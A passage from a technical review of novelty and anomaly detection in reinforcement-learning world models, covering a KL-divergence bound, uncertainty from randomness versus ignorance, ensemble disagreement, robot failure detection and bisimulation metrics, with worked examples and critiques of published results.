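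In one of the paper's tests, set in the simple grid world MiniGrid, a door stops opening even with the right key. To apply the bound there, suppose the latent state has a single variable with the values "closed" and "open". The image shows a closed door, and the model's probability for "closed" is 0.9 with image and memory, 0.8 with the image alone and 0.5 with neither. The right side is then 0.368 − 0.037 = 0.331, and the image is novel if the left side exceeds this. If the agent has not tried the door yet, the probability of "closed" from memory alone might be 0.85. The left side is then 0.011, so the image is ordinary. If the agent has just used the key, that probability might be only 0.1, which raises the left side to 1.76 and makes the image novel.

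#### What replaces the threshold

The right side of the bound acts as a threshold that the model recalculates for every image. Equivalently, the score is the left side minus the right, and delta is zero. Setting delta to zero is still a choice, because doubling the right side would also require no tuning and would usually raise fewer alarms.

The bound also depends on training. DreamerV2's training directly reduces the left side, and designers choose how heavily to weight this goal against reconstructing images and predicting rewards. Early in training the left side is still large, so the detector flags everything as novel.

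In their theoretical argument, Zollicoffer and colleagues assume that training has reduced the left side to zero and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. They then only need to show that the right side is not negative, which is true if the image is informative on average. The argument does not limit the false-alarm rate of a real model, whose left side is never quite zero. They also acknowledge that the KL divergence is not a metric and can violate the triangle inequality, so the bound may fail when nothing is new.

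Their objection to thresholds is also too strong, since a user can set one from calibration data without assuming anything about the novelties. The bound has no setting for the false-alarm rate, so a user who needs fewer false alarms cannot adjust it to get them.

#### Results

In practice, the bound raised few false alarms. The rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment tested, while RIQN's was 52% in MiniGrid and between 17% and 43% in four Atari games. The table shows some of the results after a change, with delays in time steps:

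| Change | Bound, AUROC | Bound, delay | RIQN, AUROC | RIQN, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | under 0.1 | 0.938 | 2.9 |
| Seaquest: gravity grows | 0.949 | 45.8 | 0.390 | 157.3 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 0.708 | 52.6 | 0.505 | 347.5 |
| Walking robot: much more friction | at least 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.722 | 13.6 |
| Cart and pole: heavier pole | 0.799 | 51.9 | 0.915 | 6.2 |
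| Four-legged robot: stiffer joints | 0.512 | 89.8 | 0.426 | 94.3 |

RIQN's short delay with the heavier pole is less impressive given its 68% false-alarm rate in that environment, because a detector that raises alarms so often will soon raise one after a real change, whether or not it has detected the change. Neither method could detect the stiffer joints, and both had AUROCs close to chance there.

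Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated the AUROC figures from the left side of the bound alone, so these figures do not test the bound. Only the delays and false alarms measure how well the right side works as a threshold.

The method also needs a model with a suitable latent state. With a transformer-based world model, the AUROC for Freeway's invisible cars fell to 0.771. A diffusion-based model that predicts images directly has no latent probabilities to compare, so the researchers compared predicted and actual images, which again requires a threshold.

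A detector can react to something that has not changed because the agent never saw it in training. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a MiniGrid room and started the agent on the far side of a door. In training, the agent had always walked from left to right and had no reason to look back, so the detector reacted to the back of the door. Its accuracy at identifying encounters with the disabled goal was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides. Under Boult and colleagues' rule, the view of the door could reasonably count as novel, since nothing like it was in the record, but that result would mislead an operator who wanted to know whether the world had changed.

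### Randomness and ignorance

Predictions can also fail because the outcome is random. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, this aleatoric uncertainty does not shrink with more data. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) is named after a well-known failure in which an agent that seeks out prediction errors gets stuck in front of a television showing static.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) creates this problem in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same picture. The other half show 200 random black or white pixels, redrawn on each visit. The best forecast for a random pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whatever appears, so the error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains. With a threshold of 3, every visit to the random half would count as novel.

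The same error can also hide a real novelty. If the static became a fixed picture, each pixel would still be 0.5 away from the forecast, and the error would stay at 7.07.

A common remedy is to divide each error by the predicted spread, so large errors count for less where outcomes vary a lot. This stops the false alarms from the static but still misses the frozen picture. Mittag and colleagues' best detector instead draws many possible next states and keeps the smallest error. As in the novelty rule, one close match is enough to make an outcome ordinary. This works for a ball that can roll left or right, because some samples will go each way, but it doesn't work for the static. Two random pictures differ in about 100 of their 200 pixels, so no sample will come close.

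Randomness can also result from poor sensing. *STORI* (2025) points out that observations that leave out parts of the state add to the uncertainty a world model already has from the world's own randomness. For example, wind looks like noise to an agent if no sensor measures it.

#### Disagreement between models

To isolate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train several models and measure how much they disagree. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends this because a single network tends to be overconfident outside its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calculate the disagreement of *K* models as

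$$H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution that model *k* predicts for the next latent state and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two models both give the ball a 50% chance of rolling left, their average is just as spread out as each prediction, and the disagreement is 0. If one is certain of left and the other of right, each prediction has zero entropy but their average does not, and the disagreement is 0.69.

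Because this score doesn't use the outcome, an agent can calculate it before acting, but the score can miss changes in physics. If gravity doubles while the lander is in a familiar state, all the models will make the same wrong prediction, so the score will stay low. Disagreement detects unfamiliar situations and actions, but an agent also needs prediction error to detect unfamiliar consequences.

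### Robots

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to detect anomalies in a robot crane. One network estimates hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, from recent movements. A world model then predicts the next state as if those properties still had their normal values. This is close to the CartPole measure. The two scores are Mahalanobis distances from normal operation, one for the estimated properties and one for the prediction errors, and neither measures disagreement.

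The researchers recorded 240 runs of a real crane, 160 of them with a weakened motor or a blow to the load. They compared detectors by average precision, on which random scores get 0.17. Replacing accurate motion tracking with noisier estimates from ordinary cameras lowered the score of a world model that used only prediction error from 0.84 to 0.41, and lowered AWARE's from 0.93 to 0.77. The estimated properties best revealed moderate motor faults like those the network had trained on in simulation, while prediction error best revealed blows. Moving the crane to new but harmless conditions may still cause false alarms.

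Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, found that a world model's uncertainty detected failures better than its prediction error. They trained the model on successful runs of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. The uncertainty score classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, and prediction error 87.9%. They suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even in a strange situation. But there were 16 test runs, so one run changes a score by about 6 percentage points, which is more than the 4.1-point difference between the two scores.

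A robot that plans by comparing possible actions also has to evaluate states it has only predicted. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose model was trained without examples of it entering a certain danger zone. When the model generated a sequence of the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next frame. Each predicted state looked familiar, so a detector that examined only those states would not have flagged the plan. Seo and colleagues therefore measure how much predictions of the transition from one state to the next disagree.

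Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, score each predicted state by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, then penalise plans that pass through high-scoring states. In simulated tasks with grains, rope and cloth, the penalty brought the materials closer to the goal, and the distance for cloth fell from 9.2 to 5.4. These figures use the best penalty for each task and average only five scenes. With a smaller penalty, the grains ended up further from the goal than with none. Unfamiliar predicted states can be a useful warning about a plan, but their absence is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

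Thresholds are also harder to calibrate when the agent reacts to its own alarms. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a robot's safety system as prediction errors accumulate. Its theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. This assumption can fail if the safety system makes the robot take recovery actions that were absent from the calibration runs.

A cautious threshold can also delay detection. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold of their best detector at the highest error seen in held-out normal data. For the enlarged movements, the detector took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, despite its AUROC of 0.927. A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but took only 27 steps.

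### Counting only differences that affect reward

Prediction error counts every unexpected difference, including ones that don't matter to the task. Bisimulation metrics, such as Tao and colleagues' distance between worlds, treat states as close when their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close in turn. For an agent with a fixed way of choosing actions, *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a version without the maximum over actions:

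$$d(s,t) = |R_s - R_t| + \gamma\, W(P_s, P_t; d)$$

where $R_s$ is the expected reward in state *s*, $P_s$ is the distribution of next states, and *W* is again the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose a working machine earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and a machine with a snapped belt earns 0 per step forever. Each state leads only to itself, so *W* equals *d*. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two states satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10, even if the belt is hidden and photographs of the two states are identical. Two working machines of different colours earn the same reward, so d = 0.9d, which gives d = 0 however different their photographs look.

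In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues turned all the cars in the game Freeway black, and their score detected the change with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But if the colour affects neither the cars' movement nor the points, the bisimulation distance is zero for an agent that keeps acting as before.

Learning a bisimulation metric from images is difficult. According to *DeepMDP* (2019), these metrics had not been used at large scale because they required too much computation and worked poorly with deep networks. The Wasserstein distance in these metrics compares whole distributions of next states, but an agent observes only one next state at a time. *MICo* (2021) therefore computes similarity from sampled transitions.

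When transitions are random, comparing independently sampled next states can overstate the distance between two states. Suppose a state leads equally often to two states that are 10 apart. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and itself is zero, but two independently drawn next states are 5 apart on average. Using that average in the formula, with γ = 0.9, would put the state at a distance of 4.5 from itself. With a low threshold, the state would then count as novel even if it were already in the record.

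To place a new state for novelty detection, a bisimulation metric also needs the state's rewards and transitions, which the agent has not observed because it has not acted there. A network can estimate them from earlier experience, but the estimates will be wrong if the dynamics have changed. The agent can find this out only by acting and comparing the outcome with the estimate, so the method again relies on prediction error.
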